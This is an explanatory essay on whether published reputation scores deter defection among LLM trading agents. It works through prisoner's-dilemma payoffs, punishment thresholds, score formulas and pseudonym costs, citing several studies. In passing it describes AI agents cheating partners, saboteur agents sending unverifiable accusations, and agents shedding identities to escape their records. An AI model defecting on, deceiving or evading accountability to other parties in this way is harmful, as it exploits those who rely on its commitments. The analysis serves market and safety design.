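# Reputation scores and defection in repeated trade among LLM agents: when publishing who defects is not enough

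## Defection, reputation scores and the responses open to other traders

A reputation score is a published summary of a trader's past conduct. eBay and Amazon both score human sellers, and several groups of researchers now propose scores for markets in which the traders are LLM agents. These are programs that use a large language model to choose what to offer, whether to deliver and what to write to the other side. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to trade with one another at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. One of their examples is an agent that pays a nearby robot to do a job. If the robot takes the payment and does nothing, people may not notice.

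An agent defects when it takes its partner's side of an exchange without delivering its own. In one example, Agent 1 makes good A and needs good B, while Agent 2 makes B and needs A. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. These values come from the simulated barter market for LLM agents in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). The two agents agree to swap one unit for one. Agent 1 sends its unit, but Agent 2 consumes it and never makes the unit it promised. Agent 2 gains 3 and Agent 1 loses 1, whereas each would have gained 2 if both had delivered.

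Suppose every agent in the market can now see what Agent 2 did. Agent 2 still has its 3, because the record takes nothing away from it. The record can deter defection only through what other agents do after reading it, which depends on what the market's rules allow. In the simplest case, publication alone, the market publishes the record but gives traders no new power to refuse, leave or penalise anyone.

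### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

If each agent must decide whether to deliver before seeing what the other does, the swap is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory model of conflict between individual and joint gain. Each cell below gives Agent 1's gain, then Agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 delivers | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 delivers | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

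Agent 1 earns 1 more by defecting whether Agent 2 cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1), and the same is true for Agent 2. Two traders who each consider only their own payoff therefore both defect and earn nothing, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T is the payoff from defecting on a partner who cooperates, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff from mutual defection, and S is the payoff from cooperating with a partner who defects. The second condition ensures that two players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

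Language models mostly defect in the single game, as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and on three related games. With no further rules, the newer models almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Repetition changes the incentives, because Agent 1 can withhold its goods next time if its partner defects. Responding to a partner based on how it treated you is called direct reciprocity. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. It gives a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate only if neither side knows which round is the last. In a known last round, both defect because there is no future trade to protect. That removes the reason to cooperate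 in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the present one. Tewolde and colleagues set it at 0.8 in their main experiments, which gives five rounds on average. How high δ must be to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs.

In a large market, two agents who trade once may never meet again. Cooperation then has to rest on indirect reciprocity, in which agents decide how to treat a partner based on how that partner treated others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study this in a donation game, where one player can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit, and no pair meets twice. They prove that if only the two players involved see what happened, universal defection is the only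 equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). Cooperation is also an equilibrium if everyone sees every action, the game has no fixed end and players care enough about the future. Players can sustain it by helping only those who have never defected.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium even when traders' records are public. Zhu and colleagues show this for a version in which recipients broadcast public messages about donors, and Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about every mechanism they test. If nobody acts on the records, a clean record brings its owner no benefit, and no trader has a reason to act on the records either. Publication therefore makes cooperation possible among self-interested traders without making it likely, and the theory alone does not determine which outcome a given market will reach.

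### From a defection to deterrence

Deterrence is a fall in defection by agents who could have defected and chose not to because of the consequences. A published record produces it only if all of the following happen:

1. Someone records the defection.
2. The market publishes the record under a name that the defector goes on using.
3. Later partners read the record and act on it.
4. The defector loses by what they do.
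5. The defector foresees that loss when it decides whether to deliver.

A break at any of these steps leaves the market with information and no deterrence. None of the breaks is exotic.

Defections are easy to record in a simulation, where the software tracks every delivery. In most real markets the victim has to report them, and may prefer not to. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) analyses a scheme that fines both sides when a provider claims good service and the client says otherwise, since one of them must be lying. The fine discourages false complaints, but it also makes some honest clients reluctant to complain, so part of the cheating goes unrecorded.

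Publishing who defects can fail because traders control their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) models randomly matched players who choose which signals about their past actions to disclose. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who expect to be around for long enough almost always defect, contrary to the usual intuition that a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. A trader may also abandon its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that human platforms can demand verified payment details or business credentials, whereas creating new software identities can be automated. If Agent 2 switches to a new identity, the record of its defection stays public but is attached to an identity that nobody uses any more.

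Traders who see a partner's record also need a stable rule for responding to it. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models randomly matched players who see a few of their partner's past actions, in a population where a small share of players stick to a fixed strategy whatever happens. That small share is enough to destabilise the response rules that earlier theorists had proposed, but Heller and Mohlin find a different combination of strategies that remains stable.

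Traders who know that a partner has defected may still be unable to punish it. Jurca and Faltings describe clients who accept bad service and return to the same provider because they have no better option. The provider knows this and occasionally cheats. They derive a limit on this cheating that tightens as the clients' alternatives improve. This matters for the design of any reputation score because the effect of a bad record depends partly on those alternatives, which the record does not include.

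Reputation scores also deter defection only if traders have future trades to lose and take them into account. In a known final round, traders have no future trades to lose, and Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed end makes universal defection the only equilibrium, even with complete public records. Ng and Shen add simulated traders that are programmed always to defect, so no record can change their behavior. LLM agents fall somewhere between these defectors and fully rational traders. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to cooperate when a lasting reputation made cooperation beneficial to them and to stop when it did not, while chat models often cooperated even where it could not benefit them. The chat models' cooperation is therefore not evidence that reputation scores deter defection.

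### What other traders can do about a bad record

The table lists the possible responses roughly in order of strength, as they would apply to Agent 2 after its defection.

| Response | What the other trader does | What Agent 2 loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Delivers as usual | Nothing, and it can take another 3 |
| Responding in kind | Defects against Agent 2 because of its record | The gain on that trade |
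| Refusal | Declines the one trade on offer | The gain on that trade |
| Choosing another partner | Makes the trade with someone else | The gain on that trade, which goes to a rival |
| Severing a link | Ends the connection for good | Every later trade with that partner |
| Penalty | Imposes a fine, or triggers the loss of a deposit | Something it already holds |
| Enforced delivery | Has a neutral party carry out the trade | The ability to defect |

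The order is rough. A small fine may do less harm than the loss of a good customer, and a severed link does little harm in a market with hundreds of other customers.

Responding in kind and refusing to trade both leave Agent 2 with 0 on the trade. However, an agent that responds in kind by withholding its goods has itself defected, and a simple record will show that, whereas declining the offer breaks no agreement. Refusal is also worth more if there is somebody else to trade with, so choosing another partner has its own row.

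Penalties can affect a trader that never intends to trade again, while the loss of future business cannot. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents stake assets and forfeit them for harmful conduct, and that the market rapidly block any agent that breaches trust. Enforced delivery works even if traders don't consider future consequences. In the version that Ng and Shen call mediation, two traders who both hand their swap to a neutral party can no longer defect on it.

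Researchers use "reputation" for quite different selections from this list. In the reputation conditions of Tewolde and colleagues, each player gets a new random partner every round and sees some of that partner's history. This is close to publication alone, because nobody can leave, and in their prisoner's dilemma a player who dislikes the record can only defect in return. Ng and Shen also test a public score, but their traders can reject any offer whether or not the score is shown. In the system of Ren and colleagues, agents form opinions of one another, pass on gossip and then decide whether to keep or cut each connection. If cooperation rises in such a system, the score and the power to leave have both contributed, and the headline result does not separate their effects.

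The choice of game can also give traders a power to refuse, even if nobody states it as a rule. In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand something over and the other decides whether to honour that trust. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) describes an online auction in these terms: the buyer pays first, the seller gains by not sending the goods, and a buyer who foresees this does not pay. The buyer could refuse in this way before anyone published a score. The investor in *CoopEval*'s trust game can likewise decline to invest. In helping games such as the donation game, the donor's only choice is whether to give, so "defecting" on a recipient with a bad record is the same act as declining to help. A published record that works well in one of these games does so alongside a right to decline, so a designer whose traders must deal with whomever the system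 assigns cannot count on the same result.

### Deterrence and protection

Suppose Agent 2 meets five new partners in turn and can make one swap with each. Without a reputation score, all five deliver, Agent 2 defects on each of them, and together they lose 5. With a score, the first partner still loses 1, but the other four see the record and decline. The honest traders' losses fall from 5 to 1, even though Agent 2 would still have defected on all five if they had let it. This is an example of protection, which means that honest traders lose less because they avoid defectors, whether or not the defectors change.

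Agent 3 faces the same five partners and works out that one defection would bring it 3 and then nothing, whereas five honest swaps would bring it 10, so it delivers every time. This is deterrence, and it leaves the partners much better off than protection did, because together they gain 10, whereas protection only limited their loss to 1. Counting only successful thefts would show an improvement in both cases.

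Jurca and Faltings similarly distinguish between the signalling and sanctioning roles of a reputation mechanism. Signalling helps clients choose among providers whose quality differs for reasons that incentives cannot change in the short run, such as the hardware behind a web service. Sanctioning applies where the provider chooses how much care to take with each client. Their example is a barber, who is paid whether the shave is good or sloppy, and so has a financial reason to take care only if a sloppy shave loses him later business. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, isolates the sanctioning role by assuming that everyone already knows each seller's costs and abilities. Buyers then have nothing to learn about sellers' competence, so the mechanism is useful only to the extent that it induces sellers to make an effort.

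Hardcoded defectors, by contrast, defect whatever their score, so a score can help only by protecting other traders from them.

In human markets, better reputation records can change how sellers behave as well as steer buyers away from bad sellers. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) studied a market that reduced strategic bias in its buyer ratings. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave in greater numbers, so the improvement more likely came from the remaining sellers treating customers better than from bad sellers leaving. Those sellers had customers to lose, though, and a trader whose partners cannot go elsewhere is under much less pressure to improve.

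## Calculating whether a bad score costs the defector anything

How strongly a bad score deters a trader from defecting depends on how many of its later partners act on the score. Suppose a market assigns every trader a new random partner each round and publishes everyone's record. Traders can't refuse a partner or leave, so they can respond to a bad record only by defecting. The payoffs are those Tewolde and colleagues use for the prisoner's dilemma. A trader earns 3 if it exploits a cooperating partner, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if its partner exploits it. The continuation probability, δ = 0.8, is also theirs.

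### Permanent defection

Suppose first that everybody cooperates with traders whose records are clean. A trader that always cooperates then earns 2 per round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in total.

A trader that always defects earns 3 in the first round, while its record is still clean. From the second round on, a share p of its partners respond in kind and the rest cooperate as usual. It earns 1 from the former and 3 from the latter, which averages 3 − 2p per round. It can expect four more rounds after the first, so permanent defection is worth

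3 + 4(3 − 2p) = 15 − 8p.

Permanent defection is worth more than cooperation, which is worth 10, unless at least five in eight partners respond in kind (p ≥ 0.625). If nobody responds, p is 0 and permanent defection is worth 15, however accurate the score is.

With the letters from the general form of the dilemma (T for exploiting, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection), the condition is

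p ≥ (T − R) / (δ(T − P)).

The numerator is what a defector gains on each trade, and T − P is what it loses when a partner defects in return. In the barter market described earlier, mutual defection gives each side 0 instead of 1, so the defector loses 3 instead of 2 when a partner defects in return, and the threshold falls to about 0.42.

The score's accuracy is only one factor in p. Suppose a defector's score is bad nine times out of ten when a partner looks at it, and 60% of partners respond in kind to a bad score. Then p is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is too low to deter defection. A perfect score would raise p only to 0.6, which is still too low. Improving the score further wouldn't be enough in this market because too few traders respond to it. Deterrence also depends on the defector's own estimate of p, so a trader that underestimates p will defect even where defection loses money.

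Some partners may also defect on traders with clean records. In this game, a partner's cooperation is always worth 2 to a trader, whatever the trader does, so the calculation depends on the gap between the share of partners that cooperate with clean traders and the share that cooperate with those with bad records. This gap has to be at least 0.625. For example, if 90% of partners cooperate with clean traders, no more than 27.5% can cooperate with those with bad records.

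### A single defection

A trader might instead defect once and cooperate from then on. Suppose the record shows only the last three rounds, as in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. The defection gains the trader 1, since it earns 3 instead of 2. In each of the next three rounds a share p of its partners defect on it, and from them it earns 0 instead of 2, an expected loss of 2p. Those rounds take place with probabilities 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the total expected loss is

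2p(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 3.9p.

A single defection loses a trader more than it gains if p is above about 0.26, far below the threshold for permanent defection. Between the two thresholds, a trader is worse off if it defects once but better off if it never stops. At p = 0.4, it ends up with about 9.4 after one defection and 11.8 after permanent defection, compared with 10 if it never defects.

This is because the punishments overlap. The first defection brings three bad rounds. A second one immediately afterwards gains another 1 but adds only one more bad round, because the trader's record would have been bad in the other two anyway. Deterring two defections in a row requires a p of about 0.38, and the figure rises towards 0.625 as the run gets longer. A designer who checks only that an isolated defection is unprofitable will therefore underestimate the p needed.

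Both thresholds also depend on how long traders expect to stay in the market:

| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | p needed against permanent defection | p needed against one defection, three-round record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

When δ is below 0.5, permanent defection earns more than cooperation even if every partner defects in return. The threshold never drops below one half, even as δ approaches 1, so a very long future does not deter defection when too many partners ignore the record.

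### Why punishing damages the punisher's own record

So far we have taken p as given. But the partners are traders too, with their own records to protect, so they may not want to respond in kind.

The problem arises with a first-order record, which shows what a trader did but not its partner's record. Suppose bad records are permanent and every trader is expected to defect against anyone whose record contains a defection. A trader with a clean record now meets a known defector, who will defect again. If the trader also defects, it earns 1 now, but its record then contains a defection, so all its later partners defect against it and it earns 1 per round from then on. That future is worth 4, for a total of 5. If it cooperates, it earns 0 now but keeps its clean record, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it does better by letting the defector exploit it.

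Every other trader can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, nobody responds in kind, p falls to 0, and permanent defection is worth 15 again.

A milder punishment does not solve this. In this game defecting always gains the trader 1, earning 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. With a first-order record, defecting also reduces the trader's future payoff by the same amount in both cases. A loss of more than 1 deters traders from both cheating and punishing cheats, while a loss of less than 1 deters them from neither. The barter market has the same problem because defecting always gains 1 there too.

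*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) analyses this problem for a large population of randomly matched players. *Micro Theory Reading Group* (Celiktemur, 2011), a set of seminar slides, lists the exact conditions, which depend on two quantities. The gain from defecting against a cooperator is g, and the gain from defecting against a defector is l, each divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If g is at least as large as l, permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which every trader strictly prefers its prescribed action to the alternative. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, g and l both equal 1, so permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium in this market.

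If l is larger, a future loss can be big enough to deter cheating but too small to deter punishment. For example, l becomes 2 if the payoff for being exploited falls from 0 to −1. With δ at 0.6, a trader facing a cooperator then gets 5 in total by cooperating and 4.5 by cheating, so it does better to cooperate. Facing a known defector, it gets 2.5 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it does better to punish.

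At δ = 0.8, though, the same permanent punishment fails again, because punishing anyone means losing a clean record, which is now too valuable to give up. Takahashi's conditions still allow a strict cooperative equilibrium there, but only with a weaker punishment. Dividing the rounds into several separate games weakens it, because a defection in one game then affects play only in later rounds of that game.

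Whether l exceeds g depends on the goods traded, and a market operator usually cannot control it. Which case supports cooperation also depends on who controls the record. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, players can erase entries. Some cooperation then survives among players with intermediate expected lifespans when defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, but not when it gains more against a defector.

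### Records that show whom a trader defected against

One solution is to publish a higher-order record, which also shows how the trader's partners have behaved, so that others can tell punishment from cheating.

Two rules from the study of indirect reciprocity show the difference most clearly. Under image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998, a player's score rises when it helps someone and falls when it does not, whoever the other player is. This rule needs only a first-order record, but it lowers a player's score for refusing to help a known cheat. Under the standing rule, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to a 1986 book by Sugden, everyone starts as good. A trader becomes bad only by failing to cooperate with a partner who is good at the time, so defecting against a bad partner leaves the trader's label unchanged.

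For the trader that meets a known defector, the sums are now different:

| Rule | Value of responding in kind | Value of cooperating with the defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any defection makes a trader bad | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Only defecting on a good partner makes a trader bad | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

Under the standing rule the punisher keeps its future and gains 1 as well, so responding in kind is in its own interest.

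In other games, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff even when it leaves their label intact. A trader may then cooperate with everyone, including cheats, and leave the punishing to others. Theorists call such a trader a second-order free rider. Tewolde and colleagues cite Ohtsuki and Iwasa's 2004 paper, *How should we define goodness?*, for the point that higher-order information can help eliminate this behaviour.

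The main theorem of Tewolde and colleagues uses the standing rule and applies to any game with an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that if the continuation probability is high enough, players with higher-order records can obtain the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, following the strategy remains in each player's interest after any sequence of events, including a defection. The threat of punishment is therefore credible, because it is in the punishing traders' interest to carry it out.

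For first-order records they prove a weaker result, that the better payoffs are achievable in a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium no player gains by changing strategy alone, but the threat of punishment need not be credible. Nobody has to punish while everyone cooperates, so the equilibrium holds even though punishing would be a mistake. That mistake would matter as soon as one agent defected, by accident or as an experiment.

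The strategy in their proof is also very harsh, because traders defect whenever either side's record contains anything other than mutual cooperation. The victim of a defection has such a record too, so later partners punish both the victim and the culprit, and each punishment spoils another trader's record.

To judge whether a defection was justified, a trader using a higher-order record needs to know the label the defector's partner had at the time. That label depends on how the partner had treated its own partners, and so on back to the start. The credible version of the theorem therefore requires a record with no cut-off. For records that drop everything older than a fixed number of rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only the Nash result, even when the record includes partners' partners. Their experiments use such a cut-off, so the stronger guarantee does not cover the markets they tested.

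Celiktemur says a market might stick to first-order records because longer, higher-order records take more resources to store and transmit and are harder for traders to process. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, LLM agents cooperated slightly less when given higher-order records than when given first-order ones.

### Rules that leave traders indifferent

Takahashi found a way to sustain cooperation without any higher-order information. A future loss above 1 stops punishment and a loss below 1 permits cheating, which leaves a loss of exactly 1. Traders are then always indifferent between the two actions, so they are willing to do whatever the rule prescribes.

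With the payoffs used here, a rule based only on the partner's last move is enough. Under this rule, a trader always cooperates with a partner that cooperated in the previous round. If the partner defected, the trader cooperates with probability 0.375. Defecting now gains 1 but lowers the chance that the next partner cooperates by 0.625, an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1. This drop of 0.625 equals the threshold found earlier for permanent defection, because in both cases the loss from each further defection must equal the gain.

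Celiktemur's general condition is that δ must be at least as large as both g/(1+g) and l/(1+l), which means at least 0.5 here. Unlike the strict equilibria, this construction works for any positive g and l. But if g and l differ, no equilibrium of this type can rely on a record of limited length.

The market also recovers from mistakes under the one-round rule. If half of all traders defect by accident in one round, 69% cooperate in the next round, then 80%, then 88%. Harsh rules like the one in the Nash proof have no built-in way to recover.

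The weakness is that a trader gains nothing by following the rule, since it would earn just as much in expectation by cooperating with everyone or defecting on everyone. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result therefore fails if looking up a partner's record has any cost, because a trader that earns the same whatever it does has no reason to look up the record. Awaya restores the result by letting players exchange messages. An LLM agent faces a small cost of this kind, because reading a record uses some tokens and time.

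A population of agents also seems unlikely to settle on a response rate of exactly 62.5%. If they punish more often than that, each agent would rather keep its own record clean than punish, and if they punish less often, each would rather cheat. The construction shows that cooperation is possible with first-order records, but it is weak evidence that a market with such records will achieve it.

### What a record adds in a large market

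Despite these difficulties, the theory gives a strong reason to publish records, because the alternatives in a large population are much worse.

Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2023) describe the standard model without any record of past behavior. An even number of players form random pairs each round to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees only what happened in its own matches and cannot tell who its partners are. The threat of contagion can still keep players cooperating. A player that has met a defection starts to defect on everyone, the players it meets do the same, and the defection eventually reaches the player who started it.

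Punishment that spreads from player to player deters defection only in small groups, because in a large group the breakdown of cooperation takes too long to reach the original defector. Celiktemur notes that in this kind of model the continuation probability needed for cooperation approaches 1 as the population grows. In Takahashi's model, where players see their partners' past actions, the required probability does not depend on population size.

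*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. The result depends largely on how the labels are revised, because a label that changed in the same way after cheating as after justified punishment would bring back the problem of image scoring.

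In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) use a model of medieval merchants to study what kind of record a community of traders needs. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honest trade is an equilibrium however the traders are matched, provided the future matters enough. Under the strategy they use, a trader that cheats must behave honestly in the next round while its new partner cheats it, after which its record is clear. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for cheating an honest partner, 2 for mutual honesty, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for being cheated. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, a trader that cheats gains 1 now and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the next round. Honest trade requires δ to be at least 0.5. A trader that fails to punish when it should is punished too.

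At the opposite extreme, they consider traders who never meet twice and whose conduct cannot affect their later partners, even indirectly. If these traders have no information about the past, everyone always cheats. They also cite an earlier version of Kandori's work to support the claim that cooperation through contagion is "brittle" because minor disturbances can break it.

Between full information and none, they place a judge who keeps records but has no power to make anyone pay. Each round of trade goes as follows:

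1. Each trader may pay a fee to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each either behaves honestly or cheats.
3. A cheated trader may pay to bring a complaint, but only if it made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

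In equilibrium, traders cheat any partner who has an unpaid judgment or who made no enquiry. A trader therefore pays the damages to avoid losing all its future honest trade. For this to work, paying the judgment must cost a cheat at least as much as it gained by cheating, and the award must be large enough to make a complaint worthwhile. But if paying costs more than the trader's future in the market is worth, the trader will refuse.

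With the payoffs used here, honest trade is worth 1 more per round than mutual cheating. If an enquiry costs 0.1, the net gain is 0.9 per round, or 3.6 over four expected future rounds. A judgment works if it costs the defector between 1 and 3.6 to pay and also covers the expense of complaining.

In the model, honest trade can be an equilibrium even under fairly bad conditions. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, it is an equilibrium at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, an enquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, and half the value of any damages is lost in the transfer.

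The judge's record shows only whether a trader has unpaid judgments. Yet it avoids the problem of first-order records, because a trader that cheats a known offender incurs no judgment and its record stays clean. The judge separates cheating from punishment, so no trader needs to trace anyone's history. The rules also give traders a reason to check the record despite the cost, because a trader that skips the enquiry gives up its right to complain, and its partner then cheats it. Damages give victims a reason to report cheating, whereas under a plain rating system they have already lost their money and may see no point in spending more.

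The model relies on a somewhat stronger threat than publication alone. In the mathematics, traders respond to an unpaid judgment by cheating, but Milgrom and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to trade and call the sanction a boycott. A market that assigns partners could copy the formal model, but only if its traders were willing to cheat in response and its record-keeper could establish who had cheated. The model assumes that the judge always identifies cheaters correctly.

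The history behind the model is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired it. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it means the Champagne fairs are not good evidence that real traders have managed with records and no compulsion.

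### Why universal defection remains possible

None of these results rules out universal defection as an equilibrium, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it is subgame perfect even with higher-order records. If all other traders defect regardless of the record, a trader that always cooperates earns 0, while one that always defects earns 1 per round, or 5 in total.

Judging a market therefore requires comparing how agents treat traders with bad records and how they treat honest traders. Under universal defection, measuring only the response to bad records would give a rate of 100%, well above the 62.5% that deterrence requires. But agents defect on honest traders just as often, so the gap between the two rates is zero and the record deters nobody.

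## Deciding what the score records, how fast it changes and whose name it follows

The previous section treated a record as either good or bad, but a market operator has to calculate a score from past trades. The formula determines how many partners a defector can cheat before its score looks bad.

### A running average

The marketplace that Ng and Shen built for LLM agents uses a running average. After each trade the software computes

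new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. Every trader starts at 1.0. Each defection removes a tenth of the current score, so a trader with a perfect record has 0.59 after five defections in a row and 0.48 after seven. If partners treat only scores below 0.5 as bad, the first seven victims get no warning.

This delay can make defection profitable even if every partner eventually responds. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if everybody defects against a trader once it has defected k times, a permanent defector earns 3 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in each later round. It does better than a steady cooperator if δᵏ is below one half. When δ is 0.8, deterring permanent defection requires k to be at most 3, which means partners must respond by the time the score falls to 0.73. If they wait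 until the score is below 0.5, a permanent defector earns a discounted total of 12.9, compared with 10 for a steady cooperator.

A more careful cheat never gets a bad score. A trader that cheats every third partner stays above 0.63 indefinitely. One that cheats every tenth partner averages 0.9, moving between about 0.85 just after a defection and 0.94 just before the next. In the barter market it earns 21 over ten trades instead of 20. Raising the cut-off would sometimes catch this trader, but a veteran that has just defected for the first time, perhaps by accident, also has a score of 0.9.

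Each honest trade closes a tenth of the gap between a trader's score and 1.0, so a trader that has defected five times needs 14 honest trades in a row to get back to 0.9.

A newcomer starts at 1.0, the same score as a veteran that has never cheated. Ng and Shen also show raw trade counts, so partners can tell the two apart if they check. With a starting score of 0.5, a newcomer would need 16 honest trades to reach 0.9. The starting score also affects whether a defector gains by changing its name. A single defection is enough to make a new name score higher than the old one if newcomers start at 1.0, but a trader with a perfect score would have to defect seven times in a row if they start at 0.5.

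### Windows, votes, Beta scores and written assessments

A short window shows only a trader's last few actions. With a window of three, the next partner sees a defection, but it disappears from the record after three honest trades. This quickly exposes new defectors and lets reformed ones recover, but it also benefits a trader that cheats every tenth partner. Seven of every ten partners, including the one it cheats, see a perfect record.

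Cumulative up and down votes never expire, so the effect of a new vote depends on the length of the record. A newcomer that defects on its first partner has 0% up votes, whereas a veteran with 100 up votes can defect five times and still have 95%. Some systems also hide new votes for a while so that a trader cannot retaliate against whoever voted it down. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) reports that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because they feared receiving it in return. But hiding votes also gives a defector more time to exploit partners before they can see its record. In the five-round market above, hiding votes for three rounds makes permanent defection profitable even if every partner responds to the first visible down vote.

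The Beta reputation formula estimates how likely a trader is to deliver. If it has delivered h times and cheated c times, its score is

(h + 1) / (h + c + 2).

A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after eight honest trades. The extra 1 and 2 affect short records much more than long ones, so a veteran's score falls about as slowly as it does with cumulative votes.

The table compares the four formulas, ignoring any delay in publication. The window and the votes are shown as the share of good outcomes.

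| Formula | Score before any trade | New trader after five defections | Honest trades it then needs to reach 0.9 | Veteran with 100 honest trades, after five defections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running average | 1.00 | 0.59 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Last three actions | None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cumulative votes | None | 0 | 45 | 0.95 |
| Beta formula | 0.50 | 0.14 | 53 | 0.94 |

An operator can combine the running average with the Beta formula by multiplying both counts, h and c, by 0.9 before adding each new outcome. A veteran who never defects then levels off at about 0.92, a newcomer still starts at 0.5, and five defections lower the veteran's score to 0.58. The score still separates veterans from newcomers, but veterans can't rely on old trades for long.

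When reviews combine a written assessment with a number, an agent's reputation doesn't change at a fixed rate. A partner can react at once to a report that the agent took payment and delivered nothing, even if the agent's average score barely moves. If the agent reforms, the length of time the report continues to hurt it depends on how long the market displays the report and how much weight readers give to its age. The number makes traders easy to rank, but one reviewer may give a 60 for the same conduct that another scores at 80.

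Written assessments can also explain why a trader defected. None of the four formulas can do this, because they produce first-order records, in which a justified punishment counts as a defection. A trader can write that it was punishing a known cheat, but a cheat can write the same thing. In Ng and Shen's market, the most damaging saboteurs sent messages that cited real trades and added accusations about motives, which nobody could check.

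With a numerical score, the software can avoid penalizing punishment by ignoring any defection against a partner whose score was bad at the time. This is the standing rule from the previous section, with a cut-off for what counts as a bad score. But others can then cheat a reformed trader without penalty until its score recovers, which takes many trades if the formula changes scores slowly. The software must also record who cheated whom. The private tally that Ng and Shen's agents keep for each partner counts defections by either side, so it does not distinguish a partner that cheats from one that has been cheated.

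### Why cheap names make newcomers pay

None of these formulas can deter a trader that drops its name after cheating. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse a market in which new names are free. Traders meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each trader 1 and mutual defection 0, while a trader that cheats a cooperator gets 2 and its victim gets −1. In each round, a fraction α of the traders leaves for good and is replaced by newcomers. Every name has a full higher-order record.

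If names are permanent, traders can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. If traders can replace their names for free, a cheat can escape this punishment by taking a new one. The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious trader would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick find that a more robust rule makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans defect against them with some probability q. In a large market, a newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and loses 2 if the veteran defects. It also misses the chance, which a veteran has with probability α, of meeting a newcomer and gaining an extra 1. Being a newcomer for a round therefore costs q(2 − α) in expectation. A cheat pays this only if it is still in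 the market in the next round, which has probability 1 − α. To cancel the gain of 1 from cheating,

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If α is 0.1, traders stay for ten rounds on average and q is about 0.58.

Each time a veteran collects dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so together they lose 1. The average loss per newcomer is 1/(2 − α), which is 0.53 when α is 0.1, or about 5% of the 10 a trader would earn from a lifetime of full cooperation. If traders stay for only four rounds on average, the loss rises to 14%. This matters for software agents created for short jobs.

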